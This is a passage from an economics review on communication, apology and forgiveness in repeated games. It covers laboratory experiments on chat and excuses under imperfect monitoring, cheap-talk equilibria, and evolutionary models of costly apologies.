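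Dvorak and Fehrler also estimated which of 24 strategies players used. Without chat, 42% to 61% of players always defected, depending on the version, compared with at most 2% with any chat. Under private monitoring, the share using lenient or forgiving strategies was 45% without chat, 87% with one chat and 97% with repeated chat. Under public monitoring, the shares were 34%, 79% and 94%.

### What people wrote after a bad signal

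Two assistants independently sorted the messages into 72 categories, and Dvorak and Fehrler counted only the cases where the two agreed. The next table covers chats just after the first apparent defection in a relationship that had gone well until then.

| Content of the chat | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Reported seeing a defection, directly or by implication | 48% | 64% |
| Expressed disappointment | 19% | 19% |
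| Proposed that both cooperate | 16% | 17% |
| Accused the partner of cheating | 5% | 14% |
| Put the partner's apparent defection down to chance | 5% | 4% |
| Threatened punishment | 0% | 0% |
| Apologised | 0% | 0% |

Players mostly told each other what they had seen. Under private monitoring, they typically reported having just earned 0 points, which can only happen to someone who cooperates and receives a defection. Proposals to cooperate were hardly more common than after a good round (14% to 15%), so few pairs openly negotiated a new start. Nobody apologised, perhaps because players felt they had nothing to regret when a computer had garbled their move. Under private monitoring, they also didn't know about the garbling until their partner complained.

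Some players did make excuses, claiming to have cooperated when their move had arrived as a defection. Players whose defection was accidental made this claim in 30% of cases under both public and private monitoring. Those who had defected on purpose made it in only 3% of cases under public monitoring and 8% under private. By the earlier Bayes calculation, the excuse multiplied the odds of an accident by about 10 and 4 respectively. It was true in 83% of cases under public monitoring and 61% under private, compared with 24% at best in Nottingham.

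The difference may be partly because players at Konstanz could keep quiet about their choice, as most deliberate defectors did. But silence was only weak evidence of deliberate defection, because 70% of the players whose attempt to cooperate had failed through an error did not mention their choice either.

Dvorak and Fehrler found that reports of what players had seen were also mostly true under private monitoring. Of the reports of cooperation, 98% were true, as were 86% of the reports of defection. But players reported only a third of the defections they saw over all games, and 45% in the last three.

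Pairs who talked about a bad signal were more likely to return to cooperation. For pairs who did not also chat about other things, a regression in the 2024 appendix implies the following chances that both players cooperated after one of them had seen a defection under private monitoring.

| What the players said | Chance that both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Neither mentioned it | 32% |
| Only the player who saw the defection reported it | 66% |
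| Only the apparent offender claimed to have cooperated | 84% |
| Both | 72% |

A report without an excuse was associated with twice the chance of recovery. The messages may not have caused the recovery, since players who still wanted to cooperate probably had more reason to write. Friendly talk may also matter in itself. Under public monitoring, pairs who chatted about unrelated things after a bad signal were significantly more likely to cooperate.

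### How reports restore common knowledge

Suppose Ann and Ben both plan to cooperate and to punish any defection they see, but they cannot talk. In round 3, Ann cooperates but Ben sees a defection. If he is sure that she is following the plan, he concludes that the signal was wrong. He also expects that she saw him cooperate and will cooperate again. Punishing her would start a needless round of punishment, so he prefers to ignore the signal. But Ann can work this out too, and if Ben ignores bad signals, she can defect without being punished.

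When monitoring is private and the two players' errors are independent, an equilibrium can sustain cooperation only if the players randomise. Theorists have found such equilibria, but Heller's *Instability of Equilibria with Imperfect Private Monitoring* shows that, among the equilibria in the earlier literature, only constant defection survives small changes in how potential opponents behave. The exceptions are games in which players can communicate or their signals are sufficiently correlated.

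Reports solve the problem as follows:

1. Ann and Ben choose their moves, and each privately sees a signal of the other's move.
2. Both announce what they saw, at the same time and in public.
3. Both now know the two announcements, and each knows that the other knows them.
4. A rule they both understand uses only these announcements to decide whether they go on cooperating or someone is punished.

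If Ben announces that Ann defected, she knows why he is about to punish her and how to end the punishment, and he doesn't have to guess whether she will understand. This can work even if the signals are wrong, as long as both players go by the same record of announcements.

Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, apply this reasoning to firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. A firm with poor sales may suspect its rivals of secretly cutting prices, while firms with good sales suspect nothing. If the firms share what they have observed, they can respond together. Dvorak and Fehrler cite a similar real example from Genesove and Mullin's study of a sugar-refining cartel, whose members met weekly, partly to work out whether anyone had cheated.

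### Why a player would report the truth

Ben's report cannot restore trust if he has a reason to lie. If reporting a defection makes both players defect for a while, he will keep quiet to protect himself. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Compte (1998) identifies this as a reason sanctions are hard to enforce. If the punishment instead lets Ben take advantage of Ann, he will report defections he never saw.

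One solution is to make Ben indifferent. Dvorak and Fehrler construct such an equilibrium for the payoffs in their experiment. After each round, a public random draw selects one of the two reports, and the other has no effect. If the selected report is good, cooperation continues. If Ben's report is selected and he says he saw a defection, both players defect for one round, or occasionally two. Ann then has to cooperate for a round while Ben defects, and they resume cooperation unless he again reports a defection.

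Ben loses points while both defect and gains them back when Ann cooperates and he defects. The roughly 5% chance of an extra round of mutual defection makes his expected losses equal his expected gains, so he can expect the same total whatever he reports. Ann cannot protect herself by changing her own report, because her punishment depends only on Ben's.

The punishment lowers Ann's expected future earnings by about 27 points, which is what she earns in one round of mutual cooperation. Defecting on purpose would gain her 8 points but raise her chance of punishment from 5% to 45%. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the added risk lowers her expected earnings by 0.8 × 0.40 × 27.1, or about 8.7 points, so she does slightly better to cooperate. Nobody defects on purpose in this equilibrium, so every punishment falls on someone who had an accident. The players earn about 25.9 points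 a round, compared with 27 if nobody ever had to be punished.

A third player makes honest reporting easier to arrange. If Cara can observe Ann and Ben, her report can decide whether Ann has to compensate Ben without affecting Cara herself. Compte shows that with three or more sufficiently patient players, communication can support any outcome that everyone prefers to the equilibrium of the one-round game. He has no equally general result for two players, but finds that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. Delaying their reports helps, because one decision about punishment can then cover several rounds.

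Indifference gives Ben only a weak reason to report truthfully, and he loses it if he bears Ann a slight grudge or can't be bothered to type. Barton (2026) proves that, in general games where players' preferences are realistically private, players cannot act in equilibrium on private information that does not affect their payoffs. Ben's report appears to be a case of this, because what he saw does not affect what he will earn from either report. Barton notes that the result no longer holds if the information is slightly correlated between players or relevant to their payoffs.

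### Checking one report against another

Correlated signals give players a positive reason to tell the truth. Suppose Ann and Ben each investigate the same yes-or-no question. Someone who works gets the right answer 99% of the time, while someone who shirks can only guess. If both work, their answers disagree about 2% of the time, and if either shirks, they disagree half the time. Neither can tell from one answer whether the other worked, but they can learn a good deal by comparing answers.

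In the central example of *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019), two players, Ann and Ben, each choose whether to work or shirk. Working takes 1 point from a player and gives the partner 3, so each earns 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. Each player then privately sees a "yes" or a "no" with equal probability whatever the partner did, so a player's own answer doesn't reveal the partner's choice. If they cannot talk, neither can respond to the other's shirking, so both shirk, however long they expect the relationship to last.

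If Ann and Ben can talk, they can both report their answers after each round and keep working until the reports disagree. After that, both shirk for good. When Ann has worked, her own answer is her best guess of what Ben will report. Lying would raise the chance of disagreement from 2% to at least 50%, so she tells the truth. When she has shirked, no report can reduce the chance of disagreement below 50%. At a continuation probability of 7/8, players who follow this plan each earn an average of 1.76 points a round, compared with about 1.14 for a player who shirks in the first round.

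The messages are still cheap talk, since nobody can verify either answer. Ann reports honestly because she doesn't know which lie would match Ben's report. For the same reason, the method fails if the correlation runs the other way. In Awaya and Krishna's second example, the answers nearly always agree if both players shirk but are unrelated otherwise. A player can then shirk and report at random without leaving any statistical trace, and cooperation is impossible with or without talk.

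Their general theorem fixes the players' patience at some high level. For a range of signal structures, some equilibrium with communication then gives the players more in total than any equilibrium without it. The signals must reveal little by themselves but be strongly correlated when players cooperate.

To prove this, they first had to limit what players could achieve in silence. Let η measure how far one player's action can change the probabilities of what the other sees, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. In every equilibrium without talk, the most a player could gain by always taking the same action, if nobody reacted, is

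largest payoff × 2ηδ²/(1 − δ)

where δ is the continuation probability. In the example, the largest payoff is 3 and shirking always saves 1 point, so the formula directly limits how often a player can work. With δ = 7/8 and η = 0.01, players who cannot talk will work in at most 37% of rounds.

The result also holds when signals are of some use by themselves. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) includes an example in which a defection slightly changes how often the partner receives a signal, and the players' signals disagree ten times as often when anyone defects. If players can change their actions often enough, talk lets them earn about 89% of what full cooperation would bring, and without talk they earn nothing. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) reports a similar gap for price-fixing firms.

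Players do not always need to talk, however. Sugaya (2011) proves that, without cheap talk, players who are patient enough and can receive enough different signals can generally reach any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. Awaya and Krishna's theorem covers the more realistic case of players with limited patience.

People can use correlated signals, but they may not gain from them. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), both players saw both signals, as if everyone had reported honestly. In one treatment, the signals always matched when the players had made the same choice, so a mismatch meant that one of them had defected. More than half of the participants used this information, yet they cooperated no more than participants with independent signals. Most of those who used it defected for good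 after one mismatch, whereas players who could never be sure of a defection were more lenient. This harsher response offset the benefits of the better information.

### If partners can always make up

Repeated talk may also weaken the threats that deter defection. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to play Grim, and Ann defects. Both now face 19 points a round instead of 27, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the defection, and they probably will if they can talk. But if Ann expects this, she can take her 8 extra points and then propose a fresh start.

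Farrell and Maskin made this objection precise in 1989, as Dvorak and Fehrler explain. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players would want to swap for another in the same equilibrium. Grim fails this test because both players prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment. Any other equilibrium that punishes a defection by having both players defect also fails.

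Players can avoid the problem by making the offender bear the loss from restarting cooperation. In a simple version that Dvorak and Fehrler give for perfect monitoring, Ann defects, then has to cooperate for one round while Ben defects, and then both cooperate again. In the punishment round Ben earns 35 points instead of 27, so he has no wish to skip it, while Ann earns 3 instead of 27. Allowing for the chance that there is no next round, she expects to lose 19.2 points, more than the 8 she gained by defecting. She also prefers to accept the punishment, because refusing would bring her 19 points now but leave her facing the same punishment a round later.

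The round in which Ann cooperates alone is a form of compensation. When moves can go wrong, one such round is slightly too little with the Konstanz payoffs, because an offender who defects again has some chance of getting away with it. Dvorak and Fehrler fix this by having both players defect for a round before the offender cooperates alone.

Such arrangements are harder to agree on than simple retaliation, and hardly anyone at Konstanz tried. After a first bad signal, fewer than 1% of chats contained an offer to cooperate while the partner defected. With such offers so rare, repeated talk should have reduced cooperation if the objection were right about people, but it increased cooperation in all three versions. Earlier experiments mostly had similar results. Dvorak and Fehrler report that Cooper and Kühn (2014), in games with two stages, and Embrey and co-authors (2013), in games with imperfect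 public monitoring, found no drop in cooperation where renegotiation-proofness predicts one. Andersson and Wengström (2012) found that early promises worked better when players could not renegotiate between the two stages, which gives the objection some support.

Even so, the threat became weaker at Konstanz. One can roughly calculate from the estimated responses how much a player who otherwise always cooperates would lose by deliberately defecting once.

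| Monitoring | Expected cost, one early chat | Expected cost, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 6.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Private | 8.5 points | 4.8 points |

Defecting against a cooperator gains a player 8 points. With repeated chat, partners were so lenient that an occasional deliberate defection would have raised a player's earnings. Players seldom took advantage of this. After a round in which they had cooperated and seen cooperation, they cooperated again 96% of the time. They may have disliked breaking an agreement they had just made in writing, or they may not have noticed the opportunity, which was worth only six to eight cents each time. They had little chance to discover it in seven short games with changing partners, so exploitation might still spread among more experienced players or at higher stakes.

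## Do people who harmed by accident apologise more than those who meant it?

In an experiment at Konstanz, nobody apologised when the computer altered a player's move. An earlier experiment at the same university, reported in *On the Acceptance of Apologies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2010), drew many apologies because the players made the mistakes themselves. They had to answer a quiz question correctly to cooperate, so a wrong answer could mean either that a player did not know the answer or that she did not want to help.

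### A quiz that hides intentions

Ben first gets an easy multiple-choice question, such as which of four Japanese cities is the capital. If he answers correctly, he loses 40 points and Ann gains 120. A wrong answer changes nothing. Ann then gets a question on the same terms. If both answer correctly, each gains 80 points. But once Ben has answered correctly, Ann earns most by answering wrongly, because she keeps her 120 points and he is left with a loss of 40. She can then write him any message she likes. Finally, he can take up to 100 points from her, losing a fifth of a point himself for each point he takes.

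About 85% of players could answer a given question. Ben also tried Ann's question, for a small prize, so he had some idea of how hard it was. More than 300 people each played ten rounds, with a different partner each time.

Fischbacher and Utikal compared this basic version with four others. In one, Ben could not punish. In another, Ann lost 5 points if she wrote a message, and in a third she could not write one. The last version had no quiz. Players chose whether to give up 40 points, so any harm was plainly deliberate.

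### Who apologised

The next table covers cases in which Ben had helped Ann but she had not helped him. A message counted as an apology if it expressed regret and accepted blame, for example by saying sorry and naming the answer Ann had thought was right.

| Version | Offences that were accidents (estimate) | Offenders who apologised | Offenders who wrote nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quiz | 38% | 41% | 27% |
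| Quiz, messages cost 5 points | 43% | 30% | 51% |
| Quiz, no punishment | 13% | 9% | 76% |
| No quiz | 0% | 15% | 52% |

Apologies fell from 41% to 9% when Ben could not punish. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that offenders apologise because they fear punishment, not because they feel remorse. But removing punishment also changed the mix of accidental and deliberate offenders. After a correct answer from Ben, Ann answered correctly 68% of the time in the basic version and only 42% of the time without punishment. If players who tried to answer correctly succeeded 85% of the time, then about 80% tried in the basic version and 49% without punishment. The estimates in the table follow from these figures. Accidental offenders alone could have written nearly all the apologies in both versions, so the drop does not show that fear was the motive. Fear may still have been a motive, since the experiment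 recorded only players' answers, not what they had tried to do.

In the version without a quiz, seven of the 44 deliberate offenders apologised, which gives some idea of how often such offenders do so. (The paper's text puts this at 10%, but its breakdown of the messages adds up to 15%.) If deliberate offenders apologised equally often in the basic version, where 41% of all offenders apologised, then about 84% of accidental offenders must have done so. About three-quarters of the apologies would then have come from accidental offenders. The true gap was probably smaller, because deliberate offenders have more reason to apologise when the apology might be believed.

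Later work supports the idea of a gap. Utikal (2013) compared honest with fake apologies in another laboratory experiment and found that fake ones were rarer and differed in wording and content. Receivers forgave honest apologies more often, which suggests they could tell the two apart to some extent. *The Apology Mismatch* found a similar tendency in three experiments, where offenders wanted to apologise mainly after unintentional harm. But victims mainly wanted an apology after intentional harm, when they are least likely to get one.

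### What the apology changed

| Version | Ben punished after an apology | Ben punished after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quiz | 48% | 65% |
| Quiz, messages cost 5 points | 58% | 79% |
| No quiz | 71% | 57% |

An apology helped when Ann might have made a mistake and seemed to hurt when she could not have, as one would expect if apologies work by giving Ben information about her intentions. This counts against Abeler and co-authors' suggestion that an apology may trigger a habit of forgiving that is hard to resist. They were explaining a field experiment in which customers forgave more often after an apology than after a payment. Such a habit should also have protected the offenders in the game without a quiz.

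The evidence that apologies backfire is weak, though. The 71% is five of seven apologisers, and the 57% is 13 of 23 silent offenders. In a regression on that version alone, the difference is not significant. There is better evidence that apologies had a different effect in the quiz games than in the game without a quiz. Fischbacher and Utikal also cite an experiment by Skarlicki and co-authors in which people rejected unfair offers more often when the offers came with an apology.

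When Ann could not write a message, Ben punished 52% of offences, about as often as he punished apologisers in the basic version. Fischbacher and Utikal infer that apologising does not reduce punishment but that failing to apologise increases it, because victims expect an apology. Ben could also produce this pattern by Bayesian updating, without any such expectation. Most offenders in the basic version wrote something, so a message was only weak evidence in Ann's favour, while silence was unusual and therefore stronger evidence against her.

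Still, victims may care about more than intentions. Ben punished silent offenders 65% of the time in the basic quiz and 79% when messages cost points, against 57% when he knew that the harm was deliberate. If he cared only about intent, he should not have been harsher with someone who might have made a mistake. These differences could be due to chance, but Jehle, Miller and colleagues (2012) provide other evidence in *How Voluntariness of Apologies Affects Actual and Hypothetical Victims' Perceptions*. They had an assistant insult participants and then apologise freely, apologise under pressure or not apologise. Participants thought better of the offender after any apology, even a coerced one, than after none. Since a coerced apology reveals little about intentions, people seem to value the apology itself too.

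Apologies in the quiz games affected whether Ben punished, but not how severely. Fischbacher and Utikal take this to mean that people forgive completely or not at all.

Charging for messages made apologies rarer but not significantly more persuasive. Fischbacher and Utikal see this as evidence against the theory that costly apologies are more credible, but their experiment did not meet the theory's assumption that a cooperator gains more from future forgiveness than an exploiter does. Ann and Ben never met again, so Ann could gain only a smaller fine. That was worth the same to her whatever she had intended, so no message price could have separated cooperators from exploiters.

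Apologies were also easy to abuse because partners would not play together again. Ann's most profitable strategy in the quiz games was to answer wrongly on purpose and then apologise, since each new partner heard her excuse for the first time. Players in Nottingham, who stayed with one partner, rarely got away with a second excuse in a row.

### Confessing what nobody has seen

Ben could always see that Ann's answer was wrong, but victims often don't learn of a failure unless the offender admits it. *A fault confessed is half redressed* (Utikal, 2012) reports an experiment in which victims learned of a failure either from the person responsible or through a random check. They were less likely to punish failures that the other person had confessed. Confessions were much more common when punishment was impossible, whereas apologies in the quiz were more common when it was possible. Offenders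 who are already known to be at fault may escape punishment by apologising, but those who confess risk punishment they might have avoided by staying silent.

This risk affects what the victim can infer from a confession. Sznycer et al. (2015), in *Regulatory adaptations for delivering information*, found that offenders were more willing to confess when the offence had benefited them a lot, had done the victim little harm and was likely to be discovered anyway. Ann may therefore have confessed only because she expected Ben to find out, and she is least likely to confess the offences that hurt him most.

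Participants in Utikal's experiment profited from the failures they confessed. In *The Honesty Penalty*, Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) argue that such confessions concern deliberate choices, and they instead studied people who had made real mistakes. Two workers each completed a task, and a manager then chose between an ambitious project and a safe one. The ambitious project always failed if either worker had made a mistake, so by reporting a mistake, a worker let the manager choose the safe project and everyone earn more.

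Even so, workers hid 34% of their mistakes in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, managers punished workers more for reporting a mistake than for concealing it. These punishments were too small to fully explain the concealment, and Sloof and colleagues suspect that workers were also protecting their image. Admitting an honest mistake may clear a worker of bad intentions, but it also suggests a lack of ability. Keeping the same teams together for several rounds made no difference, although managers in lasting teams had more reason to encourage reports.

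### Promise-breakers who ask for another chance

In the quiz games, Ben could help Ann only by sparing her a punishment. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer (2012) instead measured whether victims would take another risk with the same person. In their study, 229 pairs played a trust game. Ann first made a non-binding promise to return a certain amount. Ben could then keep $5 or invest it. If he invested it, Ann received $20 and decided how much to send back.

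Ben invested in 83% of pairs, and in 19% of those pairs, about 36, Ann returned less than she had promised. The experimenters then announced a second and final game with the same partner. Before it began, Ann could write Ben a message and make a new promise. Those who had broken their first promise had done so on purpose, so an apology could not serve as an excuse and could only suggest that they would behave differently next time. Promise-breakers typically apologised and promised more than before.

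*Predictable and predictive emotions*, a 2014 follow-up on the same games, examined the emotions behind these apologies. Participants had rated their emotions after the first game, before they knew there would be another, so they had no obvious reason to fake remorse. Promise-breakers reported more guilt and shame than those who had kept their word. People who reported more of either emotion were more likely to apologise, so an apology was some evidence of real regret. Guilt, shame, pride and the feeling of being believable together accounted for about 42% of the variation in who apologised.

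Ben's feelings, especially frustration, helped predict whether he invested again. Eight emotions accounted for about 18% of the variation in that decision. Adding the shortfall from Ann's first promise and the size of her new one raised this only to 20%, but then adding whether she had written a message raised it to 29%. The message seems to have mattered more than the size of the new promise, although trustees chose whether to write one, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

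It is less clear whether promise-breakers deserved a second chance. Investments in both games paid off for both sides on average, but that average mostly reflects people who kept their promises, who made up more than four-fifths of the trusted partners in the first game. Ben gives up $5 by investing, so if a promise-breaker will return either $10 or nothing, Ben gains on average only if the chance of getting the $10 is above one half. Guilt predicted apologies but did not clearly predict repayment. In the follow-up, emotions were more closely related to later behaviour among people who had kept their first promise than among those who had broken it, though the follow-up labels the two groups inconsistently. Ann also had no selfish reason to return anything, because everyone knew the second game was the last.

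Two games can show whether Ben is willing to try again, but not whether cooperation lasts. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) followed trust over more rounds in *Promises and Lies*. An apology alone did not help trust recover, but a promise to behave better sped up recovery. Trust returned after a series of trustworthy acts, but never completely if the partner had also lied. So a false excuse from Ann may do more lasting damage than the defection it was meant to cover.

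### What a sacrifice adds

Friends and colleagues usually expect to meet again, so a costly apology can serve as a signal between them. Besides their experiment with wasted money, Ohtsubo and Watanabe asked people to imagine that someone had wronged them and then apologised. When it was unclear whether the offender had known that the act would do harm, a costly apology seemed more sincere and made people more forgiving. In a preliminary study where the offender clearly had not known, people still found the costly apology more sincere but were no more forgiving, apparently because they were ready to forgive an accident anyway.

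Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) tried to replicate this pattern with 790 employed people in Japan. In one of their four stories, a friend sends you a stream of messages while you are at work, and your boss shouts at you for replying. The friend either does not know you are working, knows and keeps messaging, or may or may not know. Afterwards, the friend either travels for more than two hours that night to apologise or waits until you next meet.

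A costly apology increased both sincerity and forgiveness whether the harm was accidental, ambiguous or malicious, which was not the predicted pattern. The table shows how strongly cost correlated with sincerity and with forgiveness.

| The friend's intention | Correlation of cost with sincerity | Correlation of cost with forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguous | 0.48 | 0.30 |
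| Malicious | 0.43 | 0.27 |

If the sacrifice worked only by suggesting that the harm was an accident, it should have had little effect when participants already knew from the story whether it was. They seem to have learned something else from it, because they thought a friend who made a sacrifice when apologising valued the relationship more and was less likely to cause the same trouble again. This fits the earlier argument that a payment is evidence of what the offender plans to do, not of what happened. It may also explain why an apology for deliberate harm can work between friends though it failed between strangers in the quiz game.

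A sacrifice increased perceived sincerity more than it increased forgiveness in all three conditions. Ohtsubo and Higuchi think this may explain the earlier result, since a small study can easily miss a weak effect on forgiveness, especially when nearly everyone already forgives.

These participants risked nothing by saying they would forgive, and people are not good at predicting how they will react. Scientific American's *Apologies Fail to Live Up to Our Expectations* describes a study in which people overestimated how much an apology would help. Similarly, managers in the hypothetical version of Sloof and colleagues' experiment punished workers who admitted mistakes less than those who hid them, but managers did the opposite in the first experiment with real workers and money. Ho found that in a repeated trust game with money at stake, the cost of an apology made no difference to how much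 the victim entrusted to the offender in the next round.

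## Models in which a costly apology evolves

People bring habits of apologising and forgiving into the laboratory, so experiments alone cannot show whether those habits are beneficial in the long run. Researchers can test this with evolutionary game theory. They simulate a population of players who follow fixed rules, and the rules that earn more spread. If a rule such as "apologise for mistakes by giving up some earnings, and forgive others who do the same" can survive among exploiters, apologising can be worthwhile even where nobody is honest by nature.

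*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models players who first make an agreement and then have to cope with accidents.

### Agreements, revenge and apology

Before the first round, Ann or Ben can propose that both cooperate throughout. Proposing costs ε, which they share if both propose. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. The error rate is α and the continuation probability is ω.

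A defection normally ends the agreement, and the defector has to pay the partner a penalty, δ. But a defector can instead apologise by paying the partner γ. The partner forgives anyone who pays and nobody who doesn't, so after a paid apology the agreement continues. A player's strategy settles four things:

| Situation | Options |
|---|---|
| Before the game | Propose an agreement, only accept one, or refuse |
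| While an agreement lasts | Cooperate or defect |
| Without an agreement | Always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or play its reverse |
| After defecting | Pay γ or don't |

In most of the calculations c is 1, b is 2, ε is 0.25, δ is 4 and ω is 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. Four kinds of player matter most, all of whom defect whenever there is no agreement:

- Honest apologisers propose an agreement, cooperate while it lasts and pay γ after an accident.
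- Avengers do the same but never apologise.
- Paying exploiters enter agreements, defect in every round and pay γ each time.
- Pure defectors refuse all agreements.

The population has 100 players. Occasionally, one player compares her earnings with another's and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−βΔ</sup>), where Δ is the other player's lead and β, set at 0.1, determines how strongly earnings affect copying. The probability is 50% if both earned the same and 73% if the other player earned 10 points more. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next arrives. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues used the probability of each takeover to calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy. A share of 38% means that everyone plays that strategy 38% of the time.

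### What a defection has to cost

If there are no accidents, Ann saves c and pays γ each time she defects on purpose and then apologises. If γ is less than c, she does better to defect and pay in every round than to cooperate. The table gives total points over ten rounds when an honest apologiser meets a paying exploiter who accepts agreements but does not propose them.

| Apology payment (γ) | Exploiter earns | Honest partner earns |
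|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | −5.25 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.75 |

Two honest apologisers earn 9.875 each, and two of these exploiters earn nothing. To find out which strategy has the advantage, imagine a population split evenly between them. Writing H for honest apologisers and E for exploiters, H earns more on average if

π(H,H) + π(H,E) > π(E,E) + π(E,H)

where π(H,E) is what H earns against E. Per round, and ignoring the set-up cost, this is

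(b − c) + (γ − c) > 0 + (b − γ)

which simplifies to γ > c. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this minimum payment a sincerity threshold. Against exploiters who leave the proposing to others, they give a slightly higher threshold, c + 3ε/4, or about 1.19. That formula sets the whole set-up cost against a single round. Players pay it only once, so over ten rounds the threshold is about 1.02.

"Sincerity" is a slightly misleading word here. An exploiter who has just defected would rather pay 1.5 than lose the agreement and pay the penalty of 4, so Ben can't infer Ann's intentions from the payment. Under the simple cost condition described earlier, a payment would reveal her plans only if it exceeded an exploiter's gain from being forgiven. But Ben doesn't need to know her plans, because at 1.5 he gains half a point a round even from an exploiter, and the exploiter earns less than she would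 by cooperating. The payment works as a price for defecting, and the threshold is the point at which that price exceeds what defecting saves.

The simulations matched the algebra. When γ was below c, paying exploiters took over, and with an error rate of 10% there was less cooperation than when nobody could apologise. When γ was at least c, honest apologisers became the most successful players, and cooperation rose well above its level with revenge alone.

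### Why too high a price also fails

Honest apologisers did best when γ was between c and δ. At an error rate of 10%, they stayed ahead until γ reached about 7, beyond which avengers replaced them.

Payments between two honest apologisers cancel out on average, but a high price hurts them when they meet avengers. Suppose Ann apologises and Ben, an avenger, never does. She pays γ for each of her accidents, while he pays 4 for his first one, which ends the agreement. At an error rate of 10%, their agreement lasts 5.3 rounds on average, and each averages about half an accident in that time. The payments therefore balance if γ is 4, but Ann loses about 2 points to Ben on average if γ is 8.

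By the even-split test, avengers gain the advantage over honest apologisers only when γ exceeds 8.8. The limit in the full simulation is lower, presumably because other strategies also compete. A later summary by Lenaerts, Han and colleagues, *When Apology Is Sincere, Cooperation Evolves, Even When Mistakes Occur Frequently*, recommends a payment only slightly above the cost of cooperating and much smaller than the penalty, which is stricter than necessary given these numbers.

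If nobody receives the payment, a high cost fails simply because it reduces what repentant players earn. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) models guilt as a cost that players impose on themselves. The game has the same values of b and c, ten rounds and no accidents. Repentant players defect at first, pay γ and then cooperate, so two of them earn 9 − γ points each. A player who pays every time but keeps defecting would earn 18 − 10γ against one of them. Repentance is therefore the better choice if γ is above 1, which is again the amount that a defection saves.

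Pereira and colleagues compared costs of 0.5, 1.1 and 10, and repentance succeeded only at 1.1. At 0.5, players who felt guilty but kept defecting did better. At 10, two repentant players ended with −1 point each, less than if they had never cooperated. Even at 1.1, repentance succeeded only if players limited their self-punishment to times when they had wronged someone who had cooperated or had also shown guilt. If they punished themselves for every defection, players without guilt took over at all three costs.

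### How the error rate changes the result

In the model with agreements, the error rate does not affect the basic threshold. An exploiter who always means to defect defects more often than an honest player, and saves c and loses γ on each extra defection, so the comparison is still between γ and c. But the error rate greatly affects how much an apology is worth. The model's payoffs determine what two players who mean to cooperate earn in a game, before subtracting their 0.125 share of the set-up cost.

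| Error rate | Both apologise | Neither apologises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 9.81 |
| 1% | 9.90 | 8.41 |
| 10% | 9.00 | 3.95 |

At an error rate of 10%, an agreement without apologies lasts fewer than four rounds on average, and the players then defect for the rest of the game. Apologies more than double their earnings. At an error rate of 0.1%, accidents are so rare that apologies add less than 0.2 points. In the simulations, too, honest apologisers had a smaller advantage over avengers at an error rate of 1% than at 10%.

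When nobody could apologise, revenge was the most successful response to a broken agreement. In the version where players kept playing whatever happened, the population consisted of avengers 28% of the time when the error rate was 0.1%, and 38% of the time when it was 10%. In another version, where players stopped playing if they had no agreement or if one broke down, the share of cooperative proposers fell from 36% to 11% as errors became more common, while the share of pure defectors rose from 8% to 20%.

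Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players differ in how much they paid when apologizing and in the minimum payment they required to forgive others. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. Once such a strategy has spread, its followers mostly meet each other, and none of them offers enough to be forgiven. The payments that survived were in the same range as before, though errors narrowed it.

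Free apologies sometimes worked in this model. Players who forgave with some fixed probability and received nothing in return did better than players who never forgave if b was at least 3, and worse if b was lower. When b was at least 3, more forgiveness was better, up to a point. Free messages in Nottingham likewise helped only at the higher benefit-to-cost ratio, although the ratios there differed from those in the model.

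### Guilt that others can partly read

Exploiters in the agreement model can always apologise as convincingly as anyone else. Rosenstock and O'Connor relaxed this assumption. They argue that guilt can make an apology credible because other people may be able to see that the guilt is real, or because it may lead the guilty person to make a sacrifice, such as accepting punishment.

In their game, both players get 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim gets 0. There are no agreements or penalties, and the cost of an apology goes to nobody. Guilt-prone players cooperate, apologise after accidents and forgive anyone whose apology convinces them, but they defect permanently against anyone who defects without a convincing apology. Fakers always defect and apologise, and each fake apology convinces the partner with probability p.

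Rosenstock and O'Connor asked when a guilt-prone population can resist a few fakers. If everyone pays the same γ for an apology, their payoff formulas simplify to the condition

γ > 2(1 − n)/(1 − ns) − 1

Here n is the continuation probability, and s is the chance that a faker gets through a round without losing the partner's trust. This chance equals p + a(1 − p), where a is the error rate, because a faker who cooperates by accident has nothing to apologise for. With an error rate of 1%, the minimum costs are as follows.

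| Fake apologies that succeed | Minimum cost, 5 rounds on average | Minimum cost, 20 rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

If nobody can recognise a fake, an apology has to cost at least 1 point. This is what a player gains in one round by defecting against a cooperator, so the threshold is the same as in the model with agreements. If people can spot some fakes, the required cost falls, and in long relationships it falls very quickly. A fake apology gains a player 1 point but risks the 1 point a round that continued cooperation would bring. With 19 more rounds, a 1 in 19 (about 5%) chance of being caught is enough to deter faking even if apologies cost nothing. With four more rounds, the chance has to be 1 in 4.

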